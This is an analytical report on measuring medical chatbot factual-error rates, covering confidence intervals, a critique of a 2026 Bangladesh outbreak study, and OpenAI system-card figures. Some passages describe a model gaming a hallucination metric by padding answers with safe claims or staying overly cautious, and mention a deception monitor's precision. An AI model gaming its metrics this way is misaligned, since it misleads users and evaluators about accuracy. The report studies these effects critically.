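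Baichuan found that when training simply penalised the hallucination rate, the model could lower the rate without improving its answers. It could pad them with correct but unhelpful statements or keep them short and cautious. The training system counters padding by grouping claims with similar meanings and counting each group once. It also weights each claim by how closely it matches a sentence in the answer, so that errors in the main statements are penalised more than errors in marginal ones. To discourage excessive caution, it applies the full factuality penalty only once an answer scores well on medical quality.

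Grouping should counter repetition, but it could merge two claims that differ only in dose. Baichuan acknowledges this problem in a cache that matches claims similarly. The weighting is a less convincing measure of importance, because a claim can closely match a sentence about something trivial. Clinicians would have to supply weights that reflect actual danger. These remedies apply only to the training reward. The published rate excludes repeated claims but still divides by all the rest, so a model could lower it by adding many different safe statements.

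Even with such small percentages of refuted claims, many answers may contain an error. The claim extractors that Baichuan trained to imitate GPT-5 found about 47 claims on average, apparently per answer. If answers in the test contained that many claims and errors were independent, a refuted rate of 2.45% would mean that about 69% of answers had at least one refuted claim. That share would be lower if errors clustered in certain answers, and fewer answers would contain real errors if some claims were wrongly refuted. If the verifier wrongly refuted just 1% of correct claims, those mistakes would make up about two fifths of all refuted claims.

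### Putting an interval on a rate

A rate from 100 answers is an estimate, and another 100 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. For a share p of n answers:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

If 38 of 100 answers contain a contradiction, the standard error is 4.9 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 28.5% to 47.5%. The Wilson method, which Churilov used, gives 29% to 48%. It is the better choice when contradictions are rare. If two of 100 answers contain one, the interval calculated from the standard error starts below zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many questions.

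A claim rate needs more care because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. Treating all 2,000 claims in the example as independent would give the 3.0% rate an interval of 2.3% to 3.7%. But if the 60 contradictions were in just ten answers, six in each, the interval would be 1.2% to 4.8%. The evaluator should calculate the interval from the variation between whole answers, or between whole questions if the chatbot answered each one several times. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

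Many published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Even a correct interval accounts only for sampling error, not for a verifier's mistakes or for differences between the test questions and those patients ask.

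### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose chatbots A and B answer the same 100 questions. A contradicts the reference in 38 answers and B in 28.

| | B contradicts | B doesn't contradict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contradicts | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| A doesn't contradict | 4 | 58 | 62 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

If the evaluator treats the two rates as separate samples, the ten-point difference has an interval from −3 to 23 points, so the chatbots could be equally good. That calculation allows for A getting harder questions by chance, which can't have happened here.

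A paired comparison uses the difference on each question. Chatbots A and B had the same result on 82 questions, so those questions don't show which is better. On the other 18, A did worse 14 times and B four times. The interval for the difference narrows to between 2 and 18 points, which is reasonable evidence that B contradicts the reference less often.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results narrows the interval further, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the effect for a test of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to tell them apart, or by 8 points for a paired one. Pairing and averaging over repeated attempts reduces the required difference to 2 to 4 points. The gain could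 be smaller for medical contradictions, which Wang did not study.

### What a published rate must state

1. The questions, the reference text with its date or edition, and the version of the chatbot.
2. The numerator: which verdicts count as errors, and any weight for each.
3. The denominator: claims, answers or reference statements, with the raw counts.
4. The average number of claims per answer, and how many answers contain no error, one error, or more.
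5. The share of unverifiable claims.
6. The number of contradictions at each grade of severity, and who graded them.
7. The number of refusals, and whether the denominator includes them.
8. The verifier's false alarms and missed errors, and whether the rate corrects for them.
9. A confidence interval calculated from whole questions, and a paired difference for any comparison between models.
10. Who designed the test, and whether they also built or trained one of the models.

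## The study that reported contradiction rates of 25% to 43%

In March 2026, Hasan published a study in which 25% to 43% of chatbot answers about disease outbreaks in Bangladesh contradicted a reference text, depending on the model. These figures can't establish how often chatbots contradict authoritative sources in general, because the questions were about the history of outbreaks rather than medical care, the models were old, and nobody checked the results of the software that counted the contradictions.

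### How Hasan obtained the rates

Hasan assembled 100 questions on COVID-19, the mosquito-borne diseases dengue and chikungunya, and Nipah virus, which causes a rare and often fatal infection that people can catch from bats. Each question came with a passage from an authoritative source. GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B each answered all 100 questions, giving 400 responses.

The verifier was bart-large-mnli, a general-purpose NLI classifier. It compared each response with the passage and gave the whole response a single label.

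| Model | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| Llama 3 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 74% | 1% |
| All 400 responses | 32.8% | 61.5% | 5.8% |

These are shares of answers, so they aren't directly comparable with K-QA's counts of contradictions per 100 answers.

### Whether the classifier was up to the task

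The "mnli" in the classifier's name refers to its training data, MultiNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). They built it from ten kinds of English text, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations, but no medical text. For each line of text, which averaged 22 words, crowdworkers wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about it, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. When five people labelled the same pair of sentences, they all agreed only 58.2% of the time, so deciding what counts as a contradiction is partly a matter of judgement even in everyday text.

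Texts about outbreaks contain many dates and counts, which can mislead a classifier with this training. If a passage gives the number of dengue deaths up to August and a chatbot gives the number for the whole year, both can be true, but a classifier that assumes the two texts describe the same event may label them a contradiction. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) found that NLI models made errors with numbers and were more likely to choose the contradiction label when a text contained words such as "not". The model behind bart-large-mnli is newer and may make fewer of these errors.

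Classifiers of this kind also do badly on long texts. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) used one trained on MultiNLI to find news summaries that were inconsistent with the original article. The classifier scored 56.4% when given the whole article and summary at once, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. It scored 71.2% when given one summary sentence and two article sentences at a time. Hasan's classifier judged whole responses, so its task was closer to judging the whole article and summary at once.

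Training on biomedical text helps models detect contradictions, but only to a degree. Sosa, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Contradictory COVID-19 Drug Efficacy Claims from Biomedical Literature*, tested classifiers on pairs of research claims that nurses and a biomedical researcher had labelled. Their best model was first trained on biomedical text, then went through four more rounds of training, the first on MultiNLI. It found 57.1% of the contradictions, while a general-purpose model given the same four rounds found 42.9%.

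The classifier may also have raised many false alarms, as the verifier did in the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues. If bart-large-mnli found 57% of the contradictions, like the best model of Sosa and colleagues, and also flagged 10% of the answers that contradicted nothing, the correction formula turns the overall 32.8% into a true rate of 48%. If it flagged 30% of those answers instead, the true rate would be 10%. Nobody measured the classifier's error rates on these answers, so either figure is possible.

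### What the neutral labels mean

Hasan writes that the high contradiction rates show that "plausible yet unsupported statements remain common". But an unsupported statement doesn't necessarily contradict anything. Counting every answer without an entailment label as an error would give an error rate of 94%, and the errors would include all 200 answers from GPT-4 and Llama 3.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such a count can be. A person labeled 900 answers to general-knowledge questions from three small models, including versions of Llama 3 and Mistral-7B. The annotator found errors in 44.7% of Llama's answers and 51.0% of Mistral's, while an NLI classifier that rejected anything the reference didn't imply flagged about 96% of each. Across the three models, 468 of the classifier's 474 mistakes were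 false alarms. Many of the wrongly flagged answers added a detail that the short reference left out.

The human labels also make Hasan's figures a little more believable. If such models were wrong on nearly half of these general-knowledge questions, an error rate of 25% or more on the history of outbreaks in Bangladesh wouldn't be surprising. However, some of the general-knowledge questions were designed to draw out common misconceptions.

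If the neutral answers are left out, Gemini Pro goes from the worst model to the best. The classifier marked 66% of its remaining answers as contradictions, compared with 96% of Mistral's and 100% of GPT-4's and Llama's. But GPT-4 is unlikely to have been wrong every time the passage could settle the question. Its correct answers probably contained extra details, so the classifier labeled them neutral, because a passage implies an answer only if it implies everything in it.

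### How the worst contradiction rate earned the best mean score

Hasan also converted the labels into scores, with 1 for a contradiction, 3 for neutral and 5 for entailment. The mean therefore depends only on the difference between two shares:

mean NLI score = 3 + 2 × (entailment share − contradiction share)

| Model | Contradiction | Mean NLI score | Mean if a contradiction scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
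| Gemini Pro | 43% | 2.58 | 2.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 2.52 | 2.27 |
| Llama 3 | 25% | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 2.24 | 1.86 |

Gemini Pro has both the best mean score and the most contradictions because each supported answer offsets one contradiction in the mean. This is a poor way to score medical answers, since a correct answer to one person doesn't help another who got a wrong one. The ranking also depends on the value assigned to a contradiction. Scoring it as 0 instead of 1 moves Gemini Pro from first to third.

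Hasan noticed that Gemini Pro had both the most entailments and the most contradictions, and argues that such unpredictability may be riskier than uniformly moderate performance. This concern is reasonable if the labels are right, but the pattern could also come from the style of the answers. A short, specific answer is easier to confirm or refute than a long or vague one, so a model that gives more specific answers could get more of both labels without being less reliable.

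The same caution applies to Hasan's conclusion that smaller open-weight models can match or beat larger proprietary ones. Llama 3 and Mistral-7B had fewer contradictions, but the classifier confirmed only one of their 200 answers. Their answers may have been more accurate or may have made fewer definite claims. The 13-point gap between GPT-4 and Llama 3 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0 to 26 points when answers are not paired by question.

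### The combined score and the missing judgements

Hasan also measured the similarity between the four models' answers and used language models as judges to produce scores. A "Hybrid Factual Score" combines several kinds of evidence, and the NLI score makes up half of it. Hasan reports a strong correlation between the combined score and the NLI score and takes this as validation of the method.

Any score will tend to correlate with its own largest component. If the two halves are unrelated to each other, the correlation between the total and the NLI half is:

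correlation = NLI spread ÷ √(NLI spread² + other spread²)

Here "spread" means the standard deviation of each half. The correlation is 0.71 if both halves vary equally, and 0.89 if the other half varies half as much as the NLI score. The correlation would look strong even if the other half were random numbers, so it isn't evidence that the combined score measures accuracy.

More seriously, Hasan states among the limitations that the judge scores "were synthetically generated in one experimental run due to missing evaluation files", and adds that the trends remained consistent with expected behaviour. Because no judge gave these scores, they are not evidence about the answers, even if they look realistic. The abstract lists the cross-evaluation among the methods without this caveat.

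Hasan found almost no correlation between the contradiction rates and the judges' hallucination scores, and concludes that the two measure distinct aspects of a model's behaviour. That may be true, but this result can't show it, because the judges' scores are synthetic and their correlation with anything else depends on how the software generated them. The same problem affects the combined scores, which include the judges' scores, but not the contradiction rates, which come from the classifier alone.

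### Disagreement about COVID-19

The four models gave substantially different answers to nearly a fifth of the questions, all of which were about COVID-19. Hasan suggests that training data contains conflicting information from different stages of the pandemic, when guidance and early reports changed quickly. That explanation is plausible, but disagreement isn't a measure of error. Two models can give different death tolls because they use different dates, or emphasize different facts that are all correct. Similarity scores can also miss a contradiction between two similarly worded answers.

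A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with each model answering each question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Different models often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models from different companies chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong.

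Agreement was still a weak sign of correctness in Ding's data, so the COVID-19 questions, where the models agreed less, are a sensible place to start looking for errors. But the models' greater agreement about dengue doesn't show that those answers were right. Hasan also reports lower combined scores for COVID-19, but those include the synthetic judge scores. Contradiction rates for each disease, based on labels that people had checked, would be much better evidence.

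### What the questions and models can represent

The questions tested recall of epidemiological history. Wrong answers could mislead students and policymakers, two of the groups Hasan is concerned about, but they are weak evidence of the quality of advice a patient would get. A chatbot could answer the history questions correctly and still give patients bad advice. It could also give the wrong year for a dengue outbreak but correctly tell someone with dengue to avoid ibuprofen, which can increase the risk of bleeding.

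The four tested models also wrote the questions, which could have favoured some of them. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a translation test and score the results. On average, each model ranked its own translations first. The bias was smaller when a separate program did the scoring, as in Hasan's study. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the bias to the models' repetitive writing in less widely used languages. Hasan used English, so favouritism may have had little effect.

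A bigger concern is that questions written by models may not resemble what people in Bangladesh ask. Many would ask in Bangla, and Hasan acknowledges that using English may have given the models an advantage.

The models date from 2023 and 2024. By August 2026, *HealMed* was testing GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if every label were correct, the rates of 25% to 43% would apply to chatbots several generations old.

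### The case for the study

Hasan correctly argues that no single measure captures factual reliability. Similarity between models doesn't establish accuracy, an NLI classifier can miss nuance, and a judge model has its own biases. Using several measures is a good way to expose these weaknesses, provided that each measure is real and the evaluator reports it separately. A combined score can hide the disagreements that make a second measure useful.

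Hasan points out that people in low- and middle-income countries may have less access to authoritative sources for checking a chatbot's answer. The same error could therefore do more harm there than in a country where patients can easily ask a pharmacist.

Hasan recommends that chatbots retrieve and cite sources, that people stay involved in checking answers, and that chatbots supplement existing public health channels rather than replace them. These recommendations don't depend on the exact contradiction rate. The K-QA results also support the recommendation on retrieval.

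### What a repeat would need

The most useful check would be for specialists in infectious disease to review all 131 responses labelled as contradictions and a random sample of the other 269, without seeing the labels. This would need no new answers, because Hasan offers the data and scripts on request. People can do this kind of work consistently. In two trial rounds, Sosa and colleagues' annotators reached kappas of 0.83 and 0.84 on claims about COVID-19 drugs. The review would show whether the rates are roughly right for these four models and these questions.

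Drawing conclusions about the medical chatbots people use now would require a new study. Its questions should come from patients in Bangladesh, in the languages they use, and should cover symptoms and treatment as well as outbreaks. The reference passages need dates so that a verifier doesn't mark an updated case count as an error. The evaluator should also split the answers into claims, publish all three labels for each question, and either obtain real judge scores or leave them out.

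A current language model could replace the classifier, but its instructions would need testing too. Valjakka and colleagues first told GPT-5-mini to count as a hallucination anything the reference didn't support, and it raised 255 false alarms on the 900 answers. When they told it to count only contradictions and false specific claims, false alarms fell to 58, but missed errors rose from 15 to 66.

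## Error rates of widely used models from 2025 onward

Published error rates for recent chatbots range from below 2% to about 50%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. Even a single model can have very different rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the company's testing of GPT-5, provides the data for three error rates for GPT-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers.

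| Test | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult health conversations | Failing physicians' criteria on hallucination | 1.6% |
| ChatGPT conversations on all subjects, with web browsing | A claim with a major or minor factual error | About 4.4% |
| Short factual questions, without web access | A wrong answer | 40% |

According to the card, the middle figure is 65% lower than the rate for an older model, o3, which had errors in 12.7% of its claims. On the last test, SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and left about 5% unanswered. It had to recall each fact from memory, and each answer was either right or wrong as a whole, so easy correct statements could not lower the error rate.

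### Health errors at the launch of GPT-5

The 1.6% comes from a subset of difficult HealthBench conversations, and at least two physicians validated each example. OpenAI averaged the failure rates on the physicians' criteria about hallucination. It did the same for failures to tell users what they needed to know in a possible emergency, and for failures to adjust to local diseases and available care. The table shows OpenAI's results for five of the seven models.

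| Model | Hallucination | Possible emergencies | Local health context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 20.6% | 13.7% |
| o1 | 11.1% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| o3 | 12.9% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5-main | 3.6% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-5-thinking did far better than the older models on all three measures. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations in the hallucination subset. If there were 200, GPT-5-thinking's 1.6% rate would mean about three failures, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 4.3%. Even then, chance would be very unlikely to explain the drop from o3's 12.9%.

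A model's hallucination rate doesn't predict its results in the other columns. o1 hallucinated slightly less often than o3 but failed more than five times as often in possible emergencies. Choosing o1 for its lower hallucination rate would therefore have been more dangerous for a patient with chest pain.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still have many other faults. GPT-5-thinking failed the hallucination criteria 1.6% of the time, but it scored only 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, from which OpenAI drew the hallucination subset.

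### How reliable OpenAI's fact-checking model is

For the test on ChatGPT conversations, a language model with web access checked each answer for factual errors. OpenAI had people judge the same claims independently, and their judgments matched the model's on 75% of them. The 25% disagreement is much larger than the 4.4% error rate the model found for GPT-5-thinking, so the agreement figure can't show whether 4.4% is roughly right.

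OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that its model tended to find real errors that the people had missed. This is plausible, since checking claims thoroughly is tedious and the model could search the web for every one. But the company doesn't report how many of the flagged claims were real errors or how many errors the model missed. The same card does give a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% for another monitor, which detects deceptive behaviour. With similar figures for the fact-checker, readers could correct the error rates.

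Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the rates themselves, because the same verifier judged each model's answers. They would still be misleading if the verifier were better at spotting one model's errors than another's, as Fiedler found with judges of biology answers.

### Difficult medical, legal and financial questions

In its 2026 system cards, OpenAI measures factual errors on three sets of prompts. One resembles ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. Another consists of conversations in which users flagged an error by an earlier model. The third, called High Stakes, contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. For each set, a language model with web access checks the answers for errors, and OpenAI reports the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one.

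The High Stakes set is the closest of the three to a medical error rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, reports significant improvements over GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets, particularly this one. OpenAI announced that the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with two models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for paying users, had error rates roughly 60% lower on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had error rates more than 60% lower on high-stakes prompts and about 30% lower on the others.

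If the prompts and the verifier stayed the same, the two reductions multiply. GPT-5.5 Instant had 47.5% as many errors as GPT-5.3 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Sol had about 40% as many as GPT-5.5 Instant:

0.475 × 0.40 = 0.19

GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore make about 81% fewer errors on these prompts than the model that ChatGPT used in the spring. Shorter answers can't explain most of this reduction. On HealthBench, GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were about 11% longer than GPT-5.3 Instant's, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If errors were spread evenly through the text, cutting a fifth of an answer would remove about a fifth of its errors.

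The size of the improvement in medicine is less clear because OpenAI combines medicine, law and finance into one figure. If each subject started with the same number of errors, a 60% overall fall could also come from falls of 80% each in law and finance and 20% in medicine.

The August comparison may also overstate how much users gained that month. OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June, and its monitoring of live health conversations showed a large drop in flagged problems over the same period. In the card's passage on factual errors, OpenAI refers only to "GPT-5.5 Instant", though it lists the original model and its updates separately elsewhere. If the name refers to the original model, users already had part of the improvement before August.

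OpenAI warns that none of these rates measures how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in everyday use, because it chose prompts on which models are likely to fail. So even the absolute rates would give a patient little idea of the chance of a wrong answer. They are more useful for comparing one model with the next.

### Conversations that users flagged

The flagged conversations need extra care because OpenAI selected them because users had reported errors in them. Suppose two equally accurate models make errors on different questions. If users flag only the first model's errors, a test built from those conversations will contain the first model's weak points and few of the second's, so the second will look more accurate. A comparison is fair only if the flagged conversations came from neither model, or equally from both.

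OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses only this set to measure factual errors. It reports whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the error that the user flagged. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The second measure is a useful addition because a developer could fix the reported mistakes without making the model more accurate in general.

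The card has no result for the High Stakes set, so it gives no factual-error rate for medical questions. Two OpenAI cards from October also list only the flagged conversations under hallucinations: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

Answer length matters more for the smaller GPT-6 models. GPT-6 Sol's answers on HealthBench were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and OpenAI measures the share of answers that contain a factual error. If 2% of claims were wrong, independently of one another, cutting answers from 20 claims to 11 would by itself lower that share from 33% to 20%. OpenAI doesn't give the length of the answers to the flagged conversations, so it is hard to tell how much of GPT-6 Sol's improvement came from shorter answers.

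GPT-6 Sol's score on HealthBench fell from 57.0 to 53.2 as its answers got shorter. OpenAI attributes the drop to answers that covered fewer of the details the physicians had asked for. Patients may be better off with short, readable answers, unless those answers leave out a warning they need.

### A 4.2% rate that is not about medicine

The launch page for the same model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. OpenAI places the test under alignment rather than health and describes it as an evaluation of misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, such as saying it can use a tool that it doesn't have. The 4.2% is therefore not the share of Astra's answers that are false, and it seems unrelated to medical facts.

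The figure also changed on launch day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's rate changed from 4.2% to 2% and its predecessor's from 12.2% to 9.4%. Both had returned to their original values by the next day. The original rates imply that Astra hallucinated 66% less than its predecessor, while the temporary rates imply 79% less.

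OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was also unsurprised by late changes but wanted companies to state what had changed. The explanation is reasonable, but a two-point variation is large when the rate itself is 4%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of test items, so readers can't work out how much of the change could be due to chance.

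### Comparisons between developers

OpenAI's launch page does compare several companies' models on health, but with scores rather than error rates. The test was HealthBench Professional.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 63.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 56.4 |
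| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 52.1 |

OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade them. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI substituted an answer from Claude Opus 5, so the score for Fable 5.1 partly reflects another model's answers. OpenAI later found a fault in its setup for Astra and raised that score to 64.7. A gap of two or three points in this table is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. The score also combines accuracy with other qualities, so readers can't tell from the table which model makes the fewest false statements.

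A model's name may not identify the version a patient uses. OpenAI's score of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol is for the version used by software developers and in OpenAI's work products. The version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations scored 54.0 in OpenAI's August card. The launch page also lists each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, whereas many people use a chatbot at its fast default setting.

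### Independent studies

Independent studies on narrower medical topics have produced both higher and lower rates. An audit of five chatbots, published in BMJ Open in 2026, found about half of the answers problematic. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so this rate may not apply to health answers in general. "Problematic" is also broader than "contradicted", because it includes answers that give an unproven treatment too much credit, even if no sentence in them conflicts with a reference.

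Another study examined 276 answers about diabetes medication during Ramadan. Muslims who fast from dawn to sunset may need to change the dose or timing of their medicines, and mistakes can cause dangerously low blood sugar. About 11% of the answers conflicted with the guideline or were unsafe, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 15% if the answers are treated as independent. The contradiction rate alone could be lower, because the 11% may include unsafe answers that didn't conflict with the guideline. The combined figure is arguably more useful for patients, since unsafe advice is harmful whether or not the guideline mentions it.

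In a study of 100 answers about bladder cancer, none directly contradicted the reference, but some omitted information. Finding no contradictions in 100 answers is compatible with a true contradiction rate of up to about 4%.

The Ramadan and bladder cancer results may differ because of their topics. General information about a cancer is widely available, and a chatbot can describe it correctly in broad terms. Adjusting a medicine for a fast requires specific instructions for each drug, which leaves more room for mistakes. The studies also used different questions and methods, so this is only one possible explanation.

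### Unsupported citations

SourceCheckup, which researchers at Stanford University published in Nature Communications in 2025, instead measures whether the sources a chatbot cites support its statements. A language model splits each answer into statements and compares each one with the cited pages. Across seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their citations. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

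These percentages are not contradiction rates, because a chatbot can make a correct statement but cite a page that doesn't mention the subject. A statement can also match its cited page and be wrong because the page is wrong.

An unsupported citation is still a fault, because it gives patients the impression that someone has checked the claim, and those who open the link can't confirm it. A developer could reduce the fault by citing better sources for the same statements, which would make answers easier to check but no more accurate.

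### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table puts the main measurements side by side, including some from earlier sections.

| Models | Questions | Reference | Verifier | Unit counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5-thinking | Difficult health conversations | Physicians' criteria | Language model | Failures on hallucination criteria | 15.8% and 1.6% |
| o3 and GPT-5-thinking | ChatGPT conversations on all subjects | Web pages | Language model | Claims with an error | 12.7% and about 4.4% |
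| GPT-5.6 Sol | Difficult medical, legal and financial prompts | Web pages | Language model | Claims and answers with an error | Roughly 60% below GPT-5.5 Instant |
| GPT-5.2-High (HealthBench-Hallu) | HealthBench conversations | Medical sources found by search | Language model | Refuted claims | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (Masimov and colleagues) | 160 cardiology questions | Four guidelines | Language model, with an audit | Wrong claims | About 4.9% |
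| GPT-4o with a guideline (Wilhelmi and colleagues) | 6,291 questions from users | Retrieved guideline passages | Language model | Answers that did not adhere to the guideline | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o with web search (SourceCheckup) | Medical questions | Pages the model cited | Language model | Unsupported statements | About 30% |

GPT-4o appears in three rows, with rates of 15.8%, 10.9% and about 30%. These differences are not evidence that the model became more or less accurate, because the tests differed. In one test its answers had to meet physicians' criteria, in another it had a guideline to consult, and in the last it had to cite pages that supported its answers.

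Models can rank differently depending on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. GPT-5.2 had errors in 2.4% of its claims, about half GPT-5.4's rate of about 4.9%. But the GPT-5.4 answers contained only about eight claims each, so if errors were independent, about 32% of those answers would contain at least one. Under the same assumption, about 68% of GPT-5.2's answers would contain a refuted claim if they had 47 claims each, the average that Baichuan's claim extractors found.

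Neither comparison would be fair, because the questions differ as well. Masimov and colleagues asked for details such as thresholds and made GPT-5.4 answer from memory without hedging. Many HealthBench conversations call for general advice, which a model can give without stating an exact number. A model could have a higher error rate on the cardiology test simply because it had to give definite answers more often.

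The two rates also differ in whether they account for missed errors. The 4.9% from Masimov and colleagues includes an estimate of the errors their verifier missed, while the 2.4% for GPT-5.2 includes only the claims that Baichuan's verifier refuted. If that verifier missed half of the errors and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.2's true rate would be about 4.8%, almost the same as the 4.9%.

The table has no results for the newest models from Anthropic or Google. To compare them with OpenAI's, an evaluator would have to ask each model the same questions, split the answers the same way, and have clinicians check the verifier separately for each model.

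### Trends within each series

A series of results can show whether models are improving if the developer keeps the method the same, but a method can change while the test's name stays the same. OpenAI changed its implementation of HealthBench and began adjusting scores for length after GPT-5-thinking scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard in 2025. GPT-6 Astra's lower score of 36.6 a year later therefore doesn't show a decline. Under the new method, which OpenAI also applied to older models, scores rose from 31.5 for GPT-5.5 to 33.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36.6 for Astra.

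Four comparisons seem consistent enough to use.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on HealthBench's hallucination criteria | o3 to GPT-5-thinking, 2025 | 12.9% to 1.6% |
| Factual errors on high-stakes prompts | GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | About 81% lower |
| Factual errors in conversations that users flagged | GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Roughly 60% lower, then lower again with GPT-6 Astra |
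| HealthBench Professional score | GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 51.8 to 64.7 |

All four improved, and errors fell by more than noise of a few percentage points could explain. Progress wasn't steady, though. On the hallucination criteria, o3 did slightly worse than the older o1. On HealthBench Professional, scores for the fast models that most ChatGPT users relied on fell from 37.6 (GPT-5.1 Instant) to 32.9 (GPT-5.3 Instant) before recovering.

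Broad scores can also fail to reflect an improvement in accuracy. On high-stakes prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant made fewer than half as many hallucinated claims as GPT-5.3 Instant. But its score on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on, was 94.7, compared with 94.6 for the earlier model. Likely reasons include that both scores were already near the maximum and that most of the criteria assess things other than false statements.

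OpenAI built the models, chose the prompts and ran the verifier in all four comparisons, which is a reason for caution about the exact sizes of the improvements. However, the company also publishes unfavourable results, including GPT-6 Sol's lower HealthBench scores. There is good evidence that OpenAI's newer models make fewer factual errors on difficult questions than its early 2025 models did. The evidence is much weaker on how often they now give patients wrong medical information, because the series with the clearest recent improvement combines medicine with law and finance, and OpenAI designed it to be harder than everyday use.

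## Why fluent answers can be wrong and how to test for it

A language model can write a clear sentence about a drug whether or not it has learned the right dose. Almost every page of its training text contains grammatical sentences, but the dose of a rare drug for someone with kidney failure may appear on only a few pages. Fluency is therefore weak evidence that an answer is accurate.

### How training leads to confident errors

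Training a language model begins with predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, which favours plausible sentences over true ones. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in 2025 that this step leads to errors even if the training text contains none. They expanded the argument in Nature (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026).

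Their main example is a birthday that the training text never mentions. A model learns that a date follows "was born on", but it has no reason to prefer one date to another. If it picks one at random, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. For facts like these, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit:

hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once

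If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the newly trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because the training text repeats them many times.

The limit is harder to apply to medicine because doses are less arbitrary than birthdays, and a model can sometimes infer a drug's dose from the doses of similar drugs. The limit also describes a model after only the first stage of training, so it doesn't predict the error rate of a finished chatbot.

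Developers use later training to reduce these errors, but the usual way of scoring models works against them. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is:

expected score = p − L × (1 − p)

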